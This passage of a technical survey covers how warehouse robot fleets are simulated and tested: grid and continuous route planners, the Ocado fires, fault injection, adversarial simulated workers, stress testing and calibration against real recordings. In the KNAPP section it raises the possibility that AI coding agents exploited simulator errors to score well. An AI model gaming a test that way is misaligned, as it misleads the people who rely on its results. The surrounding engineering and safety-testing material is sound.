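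The percentages are for one slow robot, with a top speed of 0.5 m/s and a turning speed of 30 degrees per second. A quarter turn takes it at least 3 seconds, in which it could have driven 1.5 metres. A robot that drives at 2 m/s and needs 2 seconds for the same turn could have driven 4 metres in that time. Ignoring turns would probably cause more harm with the faster robot, but Yan and colleagues left other vehicles to future work.

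More detailed models also make planning harder. Including turns reduced the maximum number of robots the planner could handle by up to 40%. Building in spare time for delays made little difference with few robots and made the plans worse with many.

In SMART's first version, each robot drives to one goal and stops. *Lifelong Scalable Multi-Agent Realistic Testbed and A Comprehensive Study on Design Choices* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends it to robots that keep getting new goals, as in a working warehouse. The new simulator, LSMART, lets the planner work on the next routes while the robots drive the current ones. Each test consisted of ten simulated runs of 10 minutes, with fleets of up to 2,000 robots.

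With small fleets, throughput was highest when the planner ran often and looked only a second or so ahead, but large fleets did better when it ran less often and looked further ahead. An earlier study with 50 robots had found only the small-fleet result, so even a simulator with realistic vehicles can give misleading results if it has too few of them.

Planning more often didn't always help, even when nothing else changed. Before each round of planning, LSMART has to predict where every robot will be when the new routes are ready. These predictions are never exactly right, and with frequent planning the errors can build up. Such errors can't occur on a plain grid, where every robot is always exactly where the plan puts it.

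LSMART did not run the same tests on a plain grid, so it gives only indirect evidence about rankings. It did reproduce one earlier grid result, that when there are few possible goals, letting robots move on after reaching a goal works better than sending one of them to a temporary goal nearby. The ranking of backup methods, which take over when the planner runs out of time, depended on the map. In a cluttered space with many robots, keeping the unfinished routes and adding waiting worked best. In a building with narrow doorways, the added waiting caused jams, so planning again from scratch with a simple rule worked better.

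Yan, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *From Discrete Plans to Real-World Execution*, tried to give the planner the missing information without running a full simulation. Their neural network, ExecTimeNet, was trained on records from a physics simulator and from real robots. It uses the order of passage and each robot's speed and acceleration limits to predict when each move will finish. Its average error was 2–6%, including on maps and fleet sizes absent from its training data.

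A planner that used these predictions reduced delays by up to 21% in simulation. On real robots, the complete system reduced total execution time by up to 15.3%. The researchers built on earlier planners and mainly changed what those planners optimise, so these gains imply that the plans with the best grid scores were often not the fastest to drive. They did not report how often the faster of two plans had the worse grid score. ExecTimeNet predicts a single finishing time for each move, with no range. That is useful for choosing a plan, but supporting a claim about collisions requires knowing how often a robot is exceptionally late.

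### Adding turning and acceleration to the grid

*From Gridworlds to Warehouses* (Nagai and Okumura, 2026) keeps the grid but makes the robots move more like warehouse vehicles. A robot can only drive straight ahead or turn on the spot, and a quarter turn takes several steps. Its speed is a whole number of cells per step, from 0 up to a limit, and can change by at most one per step.

PIBT, a standard planning method, failed on many problems under these rules. It plans one step at a time and makes robots move out of the way of those with higher priority. On a plain grid, a robot can step aside immediately, but a vehicle has to turn first, which takes longer than PIBT looks ahead. The original PIBT solved 76% of the problems with five robots and none with 20. After Nagai and Okumura extended it to plan six steps ahead, it solved all of them.

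The planners' overall ranking stayed similar to their ranking on the plain grid. LaCAM, a search method that uses PIBT to generate its steps, solved the most problems and handled several hundred robots within seconds, though it can handle thousands on a plain grid. Its one clear failure was on a warehouse map with aisles one cell wide, where two slower methods did much better. It solved every problem on a similar map with aisles two cells wide. Nagai and Okumura didn't run any of the plans in a finer simulation, so their results don't show whether the ranking would hold with delays and continuous motion.

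One of their rules bars a robot from entering a cell that another robot occupies during the same step, in case the robot in front fails to move. To the researchers' surprise, the rule also made planning succeed more often, perhaps because it prevents tightly packed queues.

But the rule doesn't cover the whole stopping distance. In this model, a robot travelling at two cells per step needs three cells to stop, two in the current step and one in the next. Suppose it starts in cell 0, and the robot in front jams in cell 3 just as it should be driving away. The rule allows this plan because the follower reaches only cell 2 in the first step. In the second step, the follower can slow down to one cell per step but not stop, so it runs into the robot in cell 3. A claim that breakdowns never cause rear-end collisions requires a rule that reserves the full stopping distance.

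### What the plain grid costs in travel time

Combrink and colleagues asked how much shorter the total travel time could be if planners dropped the grid's assumptions. They compared the best grid plan with the best plan in continuous time, where robots can start moving at any moment and two robots collide only if their shapes overlap. Finding the exact best continuous plan takes too long for larger fleets, so they used an algorithm that calculates a range for its total travel time.

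With continuous time, plans were on average at least 5% better on narrow maps and at least 17% better on open ones. Nearly all of this gain came from new directions of travel, such as diagonals, which a plain grid can't include safely because two diagonal routes can cross in the middle of a cell. Continuous time and exact shapes added relatively little on their own. Halving the size of the cells recovered less than 3%.

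A grid model loses little by leaving out diagonal movement in a cube-storage grid, where robots can drive only along rows and columns. In an open hall with free-moving vehicles, leaving it out may make a fleet look slower than it could be. Ignoring turns makes the fleet look faster, and the two errors will cancel out only by luck.

Combrink and colleagues compare the best plans from two mathematical models. They don't run several grid plans in a finer simulation, so the comparison doesn't show whether the grid ranks plans correctly. It also measures travel time, not safety.

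### A company's own simulations: KNAPP

Suppliers of warehouse systems often have detailed simulations of particular sites, and some call them digital twins. Outsiders rarely see results from these simulations. *Policy Search in Code Space for Multi-Agent Pathfinding* is an exception, although four of its ten authors work for KNAPP, which supplied the simulations.

The simulations have continuous vehicle motion, with three-dimensional robot shapes, speed and acceleration limits, and robots that start and finish moving at different times. The researchers had AI coding agents write a route planner, test it in the simulation, look for the cause of jams and try again. After about 178 hours and $4,800 in computing fees, the resulting planner, CGAR, completed 775 orders per hour in a warehouse with 65 robots, 58.9% more than the 488 completed by KNAPP's own planner.

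This is a measured difference between two planners in one simulation. On the other five sites, CGAR's lead ranged from 18.5% to several hundred per cent, but KNAPP had not tuned its planner for those sites, so those results are weak evidence of which planner is better. A throughput score also can't confirm the description of the simulations as "high-fidelity". A direct check would be to run a real day's orders through the simulation with KNAPP's planner and compare the throughput with the site's records.

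The 58.9% comes from a test of capacity in a saturated system, which limits what it means for a buyer. Orders arrived at about 1,800 per hour, more than twice as many as either planner could handle, so the robots always had a backlog. At 400 orders per hour, both planners might keep up, and the buyer would then notice no difference.

The coding agents also kept whatever scored well in the simulator, so they could have exploited its errors as a learning algorithm does. Testing on the other five layouts can expose a planner that works on only one floor plan, but it would miss one that benefits from, say, unrealistically quick turns if all six simulations allow them.

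CGAR's protection against collisions depends less on the simulator. Before a robot moves, the planner computes the space the robot will sweep through and allows the movement only if this space doesn't overlap with a stationary robot or with the space swept by any movement in progress. This check doesn't depend on how fast the robots drive. The claim that they never collide therefore depends on the planner using the robots' correct dimensions, including any overhanging load, and on the robots staying on their paths.

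A separate rule requires that every robot can always return to a position from which the whole fleet can make progress. The first version applied this rule so strictly that robots moved almost one at a time and completed almost no orders. Most later work went into letting robots move at the same time without breaking the rule.

The researchers also used coding agents to write a planner for a grid competition in which a quarter turn takes one time step, the same as a move to the next cell. On the most crowded map, with 800 robots on 819 free cells, it completed 35% more tasks than the better of two winning entries from 2024. But this planner was a different program from CGAR, and neither it nor its competitors ran in the KNAPP simulations. The paper therefore reports good results both on a grid and in continuous motion, but does not show whether success on the grid predicts success in the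 warehouse.

### Moving up one level at a time

A tester can choose the level of detail by running the same test on a plain grid, then adding turning times, then acceleration and delays, and stopping when more detail no longer changes the verdict. On SMART's warehouse map, planners that allowed for turning did about as well as planners that also allowed for acceleration. The researchers suspect this is because few routes there shared the same cells. A grid with turning times may be enough for comparing travel times in such a layout.

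The tester has to check whether the quantity in the claim stops changing as the simulator becomes more detailed. Average delivery times may stop changing once the simulator includes turning, while the number of near misses still changes with every improvement in the braking model.

When there are many controllers to compare, it makes sense to run them all on the grid and rerun the best few at a finer level of detail. Rerunning only the winner isn't enough, because the controller that is fastest at the finer level may have come third or fourth on the grid. The controllers that came last may also be worth rerunning if they failed because of something the grid models inaccurately. For example, a controller that avoids turns gains nothing from this on a plain grid and may lose to one that zigzags.

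## Adding people, faults and rare events

Adding detail to a simulator does not add events that its designers left out. A full-physics simulator may reproduce a truck's brakes to within a few per cent, but if every simulated truck is in good repair and nobody ever steps into the aisle, it can run for a million hours without showing a brake failure or an injured picker. Designers usually model normal operation first because training and throughput tests need it. A simulator of normal operation gives little evidence about safety, because harm usually starts with a fault, a mistake or a person in an unexpected place.

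### The fires at Andover and Erith

Ocado, a British online grocer that keeps its goods in cube storage, had two grids at its Andover warehouse, each about 120 metres long, 80 metres wide and 6 metres high. Hampshire Fire and Rescue Authority's *OCADO FIRE CONTRIBUTORY FACTORS* (2019) reconstructs the February 2019 fire there, partly from the company's camera footage. At 01:41, arcing (an electrical discharge across a gap) started a fire while a robot was charging. The smoke detection system did not detect it, and an engineer happened to see it at 02:15. Staff tried to put it out themselves. The sprinklers came on at 02:26, but staff switched them off for five minutes, and the fire grew significantly in that time. Nobody called the fire service until about an hour after ignition.

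Crews from seven fire services fought the fire for four days. It was deep inside a structure that people could not enter, and the building was a total loss. The fire cost Ocado £100 million, according to the BBC's *Andover Ocado warehouse fire*. Ocado, its insurer and the fire service agreed that an electrical fault in a charging unit at the edge of the grid had set fire to a robot's plastic lid (Euronews, 2019). Ocado then removed the lids from its robots and added smoke detectors (Logistics Manager, *ocado fire caused by battery charger fault*).

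A fire at Ocado's Erith warehouse in July 2021 started when three robots collided on the grid, according to Ocado Group's *Statement regarding incident at Erith Customer Fulfilment Centre* (2021). The fire damaged less than 1% of the grid and injured nobody, and the site was operating again two days later. But around 100 firefighters with 15 fire engines needed more than 13 hours to bring it under control, according to London Fire Brigade's *Warehouse fire* (2021). The brigade was still investigating the cause when it published this notice, and Ocado's statement doesn't explain why the robots collided or how the collision started a fire.

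### What a grid simulator would have recorded

In grid simulators that include charging, a robot may simply drive to a charger, wait for a fixed time and leave. Such a simulator would have recorded the start of the Andover fire as a normal charging stop. If it also included random breakdowns, it might have recorded the loss of one robot out of more than 500.

RWARE would not have recorded the Erith collision, because robots in RWARE can't collide. A simulator that logs collisions would have recorded it as one event involving three robots, just as it would a harmless bump between three robots.

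| Stage | What happened | Record in a grid simulator | What a tester needs to study it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Andover: a charger fault. Erith: a collision | A normal charging stop; at most a collision | Charger faults as events, and collision speeds |
| Ignition | Andover: a plastic lid caught fire. Erith: unexplained | Nothing | Tests on real batteries, chargers and materials |
| Spread | Andover: the whole building. Erith: under 1% of the grid | Nothing | A fire model that includes the goods and the sprinklers |
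| Response | Andover: detection failed, and staff called for help late | Nothing | Drills, and realistic delays for alarms and staff |
| Access | Both fires were deep-seated | Nothing, because the map is flat | Building plans and advice from the fire service |

The traffic simulator can estimate how often robots collide and how hard, while crash tests and a separate fire model cover the later stages. Building all of this into the simulator that trains the controller would make little sense. If one hard collision in 10,000 starts a fire (an invented figure), a controller that halves hard collisions also halves the fires they cause. It doesn't prevent fires caused by faulty chargers, so the tester can't claim that it halves the overall risk of fire.

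A controller trained without simulated fires has not learned to keep robots away from them, so after a fire starts it may send robots past it to finish their orders. A separate emergency routine is a better way to stop the fleet than relying on the controller.

### From an incident to a simulated event

The tester can begin with the site's incident records, near-miss reports and maintenance logs, but these are not enough by themselves. Hampshire Fire and Rescue Authority describes the Andover fire as the UK's first in a building of this kind, so a tester who relied on British records in 2018 would have found none. The hazard analysis fills this gap by identifying what could go wrong, even if it never has.

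The next step is to model each event's trigger separately from its consequences. After Andover, a tester who copied the incident exactly would have simulated a faulty charger and a plastic lid. That test would have missed the cause of the Erith fire, which began with a collision after Ocado had removed the lids. A general event such as "fire at this cell", which closes an area and stops the robots in it, can follow either trigger. Ocado's experience supports this separation, since the company credits fire measures largely introduced after its 2019 review with containing the Erith fire.

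To model the trigger, the tester has to decide when the event can start, how often it does, and whether the controller's behaviour makes it more likely. The simulation should then follow the consequences, including what people do, until normal operation resumes. A simulation of the Andover fire that assumed working sprinklers and an immediate emergency call would have been far too optimistic.

Some events will not go into the simulator, and the tester should record them with the reason. For a site where trucks share aisles with pickers, part of the list might look like this:

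| Event | Trigger in the simulator | Consequence in the simulator | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| A carton falls off a truck | Hard braking with a tall load | Blocked floor that the map shows as free; a worker comes to fetch the carton | Damage to the goods |
| The radio network fails | An outage at a random time | All trucks in the area lose contact together | Deliberate jamming |
| A picker steps out between shelves | More often at busy shelves | The truck has to stop | Running and falling |
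| A battery catches fire | A hard collision or a charging fault | Trucks stop and the area closes | Ignition and spread, which fire engineers study |
| A shelf collapses | None | None | The whole event, so the claim has to exclude it |

Without the last column, someone who reads "no injuries in 50,000 simulated hours" could easily assume that the simulation included collapsing shelves.

### How simulators represent people

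The simplest method models the delays people cause but not their bodies. *CARVS* (Li, Zhao and Zhang, 2026) simulates a warehouse where a robot must stand still for a random time until a worker has arrived and loaded or unloaded it. The workers are "not regarded as blocking", so the simulator cannot record a robot hitting one. The delays alone have a large effect, and in some scenarios existing planners completed less than 10% of the tasks they managed at their own peak. A simulator like this is useful for claims about throughput and blocked aisles but can't support claims about injuries.

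*Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Warehouse Logistics with Robotic and Human Co-Workers* (Krnjaic, Steleac and colleagues, 2022) introduces TA-RWARE, the best-known extension of RWARE, in which vehicles and pickers have to meet at a shelf. Despite the paper's title, the pickers are robots, which lift containers onto the vehicles. A human takes the goods out at the delivery point, but the simulator doesn't include that person.

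A second simulator, which belongs to the warehouse supplier Dematic, does include human pickers. A neural network chooses each picker's next shelf, a path-finding program moves the picker there, and the picker receives a small reward for every item. The learned controllers picked more items per hour than Dematic's two standard rules, and the best one led by 11.4% to 41.3% on the three larger layouts. But the simulated pickers are trained as teammates and always walk to the chosen shelf. They don't take breaks, go back for a forgotten item or cut through an aisle full of robots.

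Every vehicle in that simulator also receives the current position and destination of every picker. Li and colleagues note that most warehouses don't track workers in real time, because the equipment costs too much. A controller trained with this information would have to work without it in those warehouses.

To simulate people getting in the way, a tester can add scripted walkers that follow fixed routes or cross an aisle at random times. The tester can run every controller against the same walkers, which makes comparisons fair. However, the test covers only the behaviour that someone thought to script.

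Recorded movements of real workers include pauses, detours and conversations that few people would script, but the replayed workers cannot react to the simulation. Suppose a worker waited for a truck to pass and then crossed the aisle. If the new controller sends the truck through ten seconds later, the replayed worker still waits as recorded, then walks into it. A real worker would probably have seen the truck. The replay also leaves out accidents that reactions cause, such as stepping back from one truck into the path of another. Recordings are therefore better for estimating how often people enter an aisle than how often they get hurt there.

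### Searching for the most dangerous worker

A tester can search for dangerous mistakes by a simulated worker instead of waiting for them to happen. *Simulation-based Testing for Early Safety-Validation of Robot Systems* (Huck, Ledermann and Kröger, 2020) argues that random or exhaustive simulation often fails to expose hazards because there are too many possible behaviours. *Virtual Adversarial Humans finding Hazards in Robot Workplaces* (Huck, 2021) reports tests on six industrial workplaces using a virtual human that learns to provoke unsafe situations.

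*Testing Robot System Safety by creating Hazardous Human Worker Behavior in Simulation* (Huck, Ledermann and Kröger, 2021) gives the most detailed results. Its simulated worker fetches parts for a robot arm, and a driverless vehicle carries the finished parts away. The worker has four possible actions: walk to the other station, pick up a part, wait, and put the part down. One work cycle has six actions, so there are $4^6 = 4{,}096$ possible sequences. The worker's walking speed and the two coordinates of the place where the worker puts the part also vary. Trying only five values for each would mean simulating 512,000 behaviours.

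The researchers reduced this number to 266 by removing sequences that are physically impossible, such as putting down a part before picking it up. To reduce it further, they ranked the remaining sequences by how many basic errors separate them from the correct one, because a worker is more likely to skip one step than to do everything in the wrong order. A basic error is an added, missing or replaced action, or two neighbouring actions in the wrong order.

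A risk score guides the search:

$$r = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the robot is slower than a set speed} \\ e^{-d} & \text{if it is faster and at distance } d \text{ from the worker} \\ 1 + F/F_{\max} & \text{if it is faster and touches the worker with force } F \end{cases}$$

$F_{\max}$ is the permitted force for the body part involved. With $d$ in metres, a fast robot 1 metre away scores 0.37, and one 10 centimetres away scores 0.90. The search first runs sequences with normal movements, then adjusts the speed and positions in the highest-scoring ones to raise their scores further. Huck and colleagues counted a behaviour as hazardous if it scored above 1.7, which means contact at more than 70% of the permitted force.

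They had built safety flaws into the workplace on purpose, so there was something to find. They ran each method ten times and compared the average number of hazardous behaviours it found:

| Search method | 300 simulation runs | 500 simulation runs |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 17.2 | 26.7 |
| Always refine the riskiest sequence next | 16.9 | 34.0 |
| Refine riskier sequences with higher probability | 11.9 | 23.7 |

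With 500 runs, a search that always refined the riskiest sequence found 27% more hazards than random choice. With 300 runs it had no advantage, probably because it spends at most 60% of its runs on first trials and so could try only 180 of the 266 sequences. With 500 it could try them all and have 234 runs left for refinement. But the hazards it found with 300 runs involved an average of 2.6 basic errors, compared with 3.0 for random choice, so they were closer to normal work and may be more useful to a site owner.

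Nobody knows how many hazards every method missed, because an exhaustive search would have taken too long. Huck and colleagues point out that their worker cannot stray from the walking path. A warehouse version would need other actions, such as crouching, reaching into an aisle or turning back for a dropped scanner. The search would also never look for accidents in which a slow robot pins someone's hand against a shelf, because they score zero.

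### Injecting faults

Fault injection means deliberately switching on a fault during a simulated run. The main practical difficulty is putting the fault in the right place. The truck in the stopping-distance example normally needs 2.85 metres to stop from 3 m/s, but it needs 4.35 metres if worn brakes reduce its deceleration from 2 to 1.2 m/s². To test this fault, the tester has to change the simulated brakes but not the deceleration value that the controller uses for planning. If both change, the controller leaves a larger gap and the fault does no harm, whereas on a real site the controller would still be using the old value.

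Lost messages need similar care, because faults often affect many robots at once. At Andover, all the robots received their data over one private wireless network. If each of 500 simulated robots independently loses contact 1% of the time, about five are out of contact at any moment, and the simulator will practically never show all 500 losing contact together. On a real site, one failed network component could cut off all of them. The tester should also check what happens when a robot leaves a crossing but its report of leaving is lost. Traffic will back up if the next robot waits, but robots may collide if the software assumes after a few seconds that the crossing is clear.

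When a truck drops a carton, the map still shows that stretch of floor as clear, and the carton may lie below the plane that the laser scanner sweeps. The simulator therefore needs separate records of what is on the floor and what the controller has detected. It also needs to model the worker who comes to pick up the carton, since that person is at greater risk than any robot.

How dangerous a fault is often depends on when it happens. If a truck needs its full braking power only 1% of the time, 100 brake faults at random moments have a 37% chance of missing every such moment. Injecting the fault just before a hard stop makes most of those runs unnecessary. The planner's limits are also worth testing. Li and colleagues mention a planner that handles delays up to a fixed number of steps without replanning, so a test of it should include delays one step longer.

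### Deadlock

Deadlock, in which robots wait for one another indefinitely, may not show up in a plain grid simulator. Suppose four robots stand on a square of four cells, and each needs the cell occupied by the robot ahead. In the simulator, all four can move at the same moment without sharing or swapping cells. Real robots that can enter a cell only after the previous robot has reported leaving it will wait forever.

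A site can prevent deadlocks with fixed rules such as one-way aisles, avoid them by checking before each move that every robot will still have a way out, or detect them afterwards and send one robot back. TA-RWARE handles them after they occur. Robots whose paths clash get a fixed time to find new routes, and if they fail, they can choose another destination, according to a copy of its documentation on Ecosyste.ms (*task-assignment-robotic-warehouse*). A real fleet without such a rule would stay stuck, so the tester should count how often the time limit expires.

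Identical controllers seem to make the problem worse. In the larger TA-RWARE warehouse, Krnjaic and colleagues measured 72.1 picks per hour when all robots of the same type shared one network, and 82.2 when each robot had its own network and they shared only experience. The researchers attribute the difference to delays from frequent collisions or deadlocks between robots that behave the same way. Adding a manager that sent the robots to different zones raised the shared network's result to 85.0 picks per hour.

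In a University of Magdeburg dissertation, *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots*, Müller (2025) compared learned controllers with conventional methods. Müller built grid layouts in which deadlocks can occur, including narrow passages and a warehouse with slanted aisles, and ran a further test in separate simulation software. The learned controllers did better in complex, congested layouts, especially when robots trained together with shared information but then acted independently. In simpler layouts, or where robots had plenty of room, hand-written rules remained competitive and needed less computing power.

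These results also come from simulation, and they measure traffic flow rather than injuries, although technicians make fewer trips onto the floor when there are fewer deadlocks. A simulator with too little congestion can therefore lead a tester to choose the wrong controller. The tester should match the number of robots at the site's busiest hour, because an average hour may never produce the situations in which the methods differ.

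### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely way a system can fail. Almost any robot will hit a simulated person who throws themselves in front of it, so a search that reports only such cases is of little use. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) describes the method in detail.

The method uses reinforcement learning, but the learner controls the surroundings instead of the robot. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) sets out the loop. At each step, the learner chooses a disturbance, such as a lost message or a person's next movement. The simulator applies it and lets the controller respond. It then returns the probability of that disturbance and whether a failure has occurred. If $x_t$ is the disturbance at step $t$ and $s_t$ the state of the simulation, the learner looks for

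$$\max_{x_0,\dots,x_T} \sum_{t=0}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid s_t) \quad \text{such that a failure occurs by step } T$$

Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the most probable sequence of disturbances that ends in a failure has the highest sum. The learner does not need to know how the controller works. One version needs only control over the simulator's random numbers, so it can test a neural network or a supplier's closed-source software.

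The search's result depends heavily on the probabilities the tester supplies. Suppose a truck collides if its brakes fail completely, which has a probability of one in a million, or if it misses five position messages in a row. If each message is lost independently with a probability of 2%, the probability of losing five in a row is about one in 300 million, and the search reports the brake failure. But radio faults tend to last. If the probability of losing a message is 80% when the previous one was lost, the probability of losing five in a row rises to 0.8%, and the search reports the radio failure instead. Lee and colleagues assume that disturbances are independent from one step to the next, but they let the probabilities depend on the state, so a tester can include bursts of lost messages by making "the radio link is down" part of the state.

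Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, which warns pilots of impending collisions, in simulated encounters between two or three aircraft. They also developed a version of the test that searches for situations in which a new system fails and an existing one doesn't. A warehouse owner could use it to find situations in which the learned controller causes a collision and the old one doesn't. Running the search in the other direction also makes sense, because the old controller may fail in situations that the learned one handles well.

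A failure found in this way has happened only in the model, so the tester still has to check that real trucks could follow the same steps. The number of failures is not a failure rate either. Huck and colleagues found 34 hazardous behaviours in 500 runs, but this doesn't mean that workers get hurt in 7% of work cycles, because the search chose the mistakes. Even the probability of the most likely path covers only that path, and thousands of less likely ones may add up to more. (Estimating the total needs other methods, which come later.)

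A search that finds no failures does not prove that there are none. Lee and colleagues note that formal verification, which checks every case mathematically, can prove that a model contains no failures, but it is hard to apply to large systems and often requires a simplified model. An easier check is to plant flaws, as Huck and colleagues did, and see how many the search finds. If it misses a truck whose brakes the tester has disconnected, then finding nothing else is only weak evidence that no other failures exist.

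## Checking the simulator against the real warehouse

Testers need measurements from the site to learn whether a simulator matches the real warehouse, because planting a flaw in the simulator only shows whether a search can find it there. It makes sense to start with recordings of ordinary driving, which many sites already have, and to leave trials of new controllers on real robots until last, because these trials cost the most and carry the most risk.

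### Replaying recorded driving

In a replay, the tester starts a simulated truck in the same position and with the same load as a real one, then sends it the recorded commands at the recorded times. The controller isn't involved, so any difference between the two movements comes from the simulated vehicle, the simulated floor or the recording. The recording is worth checking first, because if two clocks in it disagree by 0.1 seconds, a truck moving at 3 m/s appears 30 cm from where it was.

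Small errors also build up over a long replay. A heading error of 1 degree moves a truck 17 cm sideways after 10 metres, even if the simulated brakes are perfect. To limit this, the tester can restart the simulated truck from its recorded position every few seconds and compare the quantity the claim depends on, such as the distance from brake command to standstill for a claim about stopping.

The type of error usually indicates its cause. If the simulated truck starts to slow down too early, the simulated delay is too short. If it starts to slow down at the right moment but stops in a shorter distance than the real truck, the simulated brakes are too strong or the simulated load is too light.

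### Fitting friction and delay

The tester can then adjust values such as friction and delay until the replay matches. One kind of recording is rarely enough, because an error in one value can cancel out an error in another. For example, a real truck might need 3 metres to stop from 3 m/s. The stopping-distance formula gives 3 metres for a delay of 0.25 seconds and a deceleration of 2 m/s², but also for a delay of 0.2 seconds and a deceleration of 1.875 m/s².

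In front of a stationary obstacle at that speed, it doesn't matter which pair is right. It does matter when the truck follows another one that brakes equally hard, because the gap then shrinks by the distance covered during the delay, which is 75 cm for the first pair and 60 cm for the other. Dividing the formula by the speed shows how to tell them apart:

$$\frac{D}{v} = t + \frac{v}{2a}$$

This is a straight line in $v$, so stops from two different speeds determine both values. If the same truck stops in 0.5 metres from 1 m/s, only the delay of 0.25 seconds and the deceleration of 2 m/s² fit both stops.

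Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) faced the same problem in *Genie Sim Benchmark*, with 98 unknown values for each robot arm. They recorded 18 movements per arm, starting with constant-speed sweeps that isolate friction and ending with all seven joints moving together. They still do not claim to have found a unique value for every property.

Fitted values may also work only in the simulator they came from. Yang and colleagues fitted the contact settings of a sponge in one physics engine, the part of a simulator that calculates motion and forces, and then used them in another. In the second engine, the error in the sponge's position rose from 25.5 mm with the original settings to 524.6 mm with the fitted ones, and the simulated gripper failed to lift the sponge. The team got the task working again by changing the contact settings for the second engine, so a site that switches engines should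 expect to repeat its checks.

Some mismatches remain whatever values the tester chooses, because the simulator lacks the process that causes them. Yu and Liu (2026), in *Neural Fidelity Calibration for Informative Sim-to-Real Adaptation*, a revision of a version from April 2025, add a learned correction for what is left over:

$$s_{t+1} = f_{\psi}(s_t, a_t) + g_{\phi}(s_t, a_t) + \epsilon$$

Here $f_\psi$ is the simulator with fitted physical values $\psi$ (such as masses and friction), $g_\phi$ is the correction, and $\epsilon$ is noise. The method also corrects for errors in the robot's map of the terrain. The test robot had four wheels, one with a broken axle, and drove over snow, mud and wet grass. The fitted damping for the wheel with the broken axle was about zero, as expected for a wheel that spins freely.

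Controllers retrained in the simulator completed 52% of laps on rough ground when Yu and Liu fitted only the physical values, and 70% when they added the corrections. A controller retrained on the real recordings alone completed 26%. Each percentage comes from 27 laps, so the corrections gained about five laps, which could partly be luck. Yu and Liu could not measure the true leftover mismatch outdoors, so they judged the corrections by how well the controllers drove. A tester who needs the simulator to model braking accurately should measure the braking error directly, because a controller can improve even if the simulator still models braking inaccurately.

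### Testing on data the fit never used

A simulator with many adjustable values can match the recordings used to fit it and still fail to match new ones. The tester should therefore keep some recordings out of the fitting, preferably whole days, because neighbouring seconds of the same drive are almost identical. The held-out recordings should include the conditions named in the claim, such as the heaviest permitted load.

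Yang and colleagues set aside a 33-second recording in which a person steered the arms remotely. The joints' average position errors ranged from 0.35 to 2.0 degrees. If the hand is one metre from the shoulder, a 2-degree error at the shoulder moves the hand by 3.5 cm. That may be acceptable for reaching into a large bin but not for predicting whether a finger touches a picker. With only one recording and no repeats, it is also hard to tell how much these errors vary.

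If the simulator fails this test, the tester can look for the condition that differs, refit the simulator and test it again. The second test needs new recordings because the old ones influenced the fit. Alternatively, the tester can narrow the claim to certain conditions, such as dry floors.

### Running the same controllers in both places

A simulator can pass every replay of recorded commands and still predict a controller's behavior incorrectly, because recorded commands don't change in response to sensor readings. When a controller is running, a slightly wrong reading changes its next action, which changes what it observes afterwards. Paired trials test for this by running the same controller from matched starting conditions in the simulator and on the real system.

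A team could check the simulator by running the same controllers on the same orders in simulation and in a closed-off warehouse aisle with soft obstacles, repeating each starting condition several times. The trials should include the existing controller and a deliberately careless one that runs at low speed. If every controller collides equally often, the trials cannot show whether the simulator ranks them correctly.

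Kadian and colleagues (2020) established this approach for navigation in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, using a small wheeled robot. The correlation between simulated and real success was initially only 0.18, mainly because controllers had learned to slide along walls after hitting them, which the simulator allowed but the real robot could not do. Changing the simulator's settings raised the correlation to 0.84. SIMPLER (2024) used paired evaluations for robot arms.

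The tester should compare success, violations and kinds of failure separately. Suppose there are five collisions in 100 runs both in the simulator and on the real floor. If late braking causes all the simulated collisions and blocked sensors cause all the real ones, the rates agree only by coincidence, and better brakes would prevent collisions only in the simulator.

| Check | Sign of failure | What to do |
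|---|---|---|
| Replay | The simulated truck moves or stops differently | Check the recording, then correct the delay, brakes or load |
| Fitting | No plausible values match, or several sets match equally well | Add the missing process, or record other manoeuvres |
| Unused data | Errors are much larger than on the fitted recordings | Find the new condition and retest on fresh data, or narrow the claim |
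| Paired trials: success | One side completes more tasks | Find the moment at which matched runs begin to differ |
| Paired trials: violations | The rates or rankings differ | Check that both sides count the same events, and don't use the simulated rates until they agree |
| Paired trials: kinds of failure | A real failure never occurs in the simulator | Add its cause and repeat earlier tests that found no failures |

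### Level, ranking and correlation

Suppose a tester compares four controllers and finds these violation rates:

| Controller | Simulator | Real floor |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 2% |
| B | 2% | 4% |
| C | 3% | 6% |
| D | 4% | 8% |

The error in level is the difference between the simulated and the real rate, which averages 2.5 percentage points here. Rank agreement is the share of pairs that the simulator puts in the right order, here six out of six. Pearson correlation measures how closely the points follow a straight line:

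$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2}}$$

Here $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the simulated and real rates of controller $i$, and $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ are their averages. The result lies between −1 and 1. In the example, it is $10/(\sqrt{5}\times\sqrt{20}) = 1$, a perfect correlation, although every simulated rate is half the real one. As with the unrealistic brakes in the first section, the simulator ranks the controllers correctly but gets their rates wrong. With a limit of 5%, C and D would pass in the simulator and fail on the real floor.

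A high correlation does not even guarantee the right ranking if the data mix easy and hard tasks. In this second invented example, the numbers are success rates:

| Task | Controller | Simulator | Real floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | A | 80% | 90% |
| Easy | B | 90% | 80% |
| Hard | A | 10% | 20% |
| Hard | B | 20% | 10% |

The correlation between simulated and real results is 0.96, but choosing a controller based on the simulated results gives the wrong one for both tasks. Nearly all of the correlation comes from the difference between the tasks.

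Yang and colleagues tested 22 combinations of robot and task in matched layouts, with equal numbers of simulated and real trials. Their main result was a correlation of 0.97 between the simulated and real scores. But each combination has only one simulated score and one real score, so the correlation mostly shows that tasks which are hard for real robots are also hard in the simulator. It can't show whether the better of two controllers for the same task would also score higher in the simulator.

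The average error of 0.04, on a scale from 0 to 1, better shows how close the simulated scores are to the real ones. Among the 14 combinations scored both before and after fitting, the average error fell from 0.055 to 0.044. The error decreased for eight, stayed the same for five and increased for one. The scores give credit for completed stages of a task and do not count violations, so they do not measure safety.

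### ManiGuard: success agreed, violations did not

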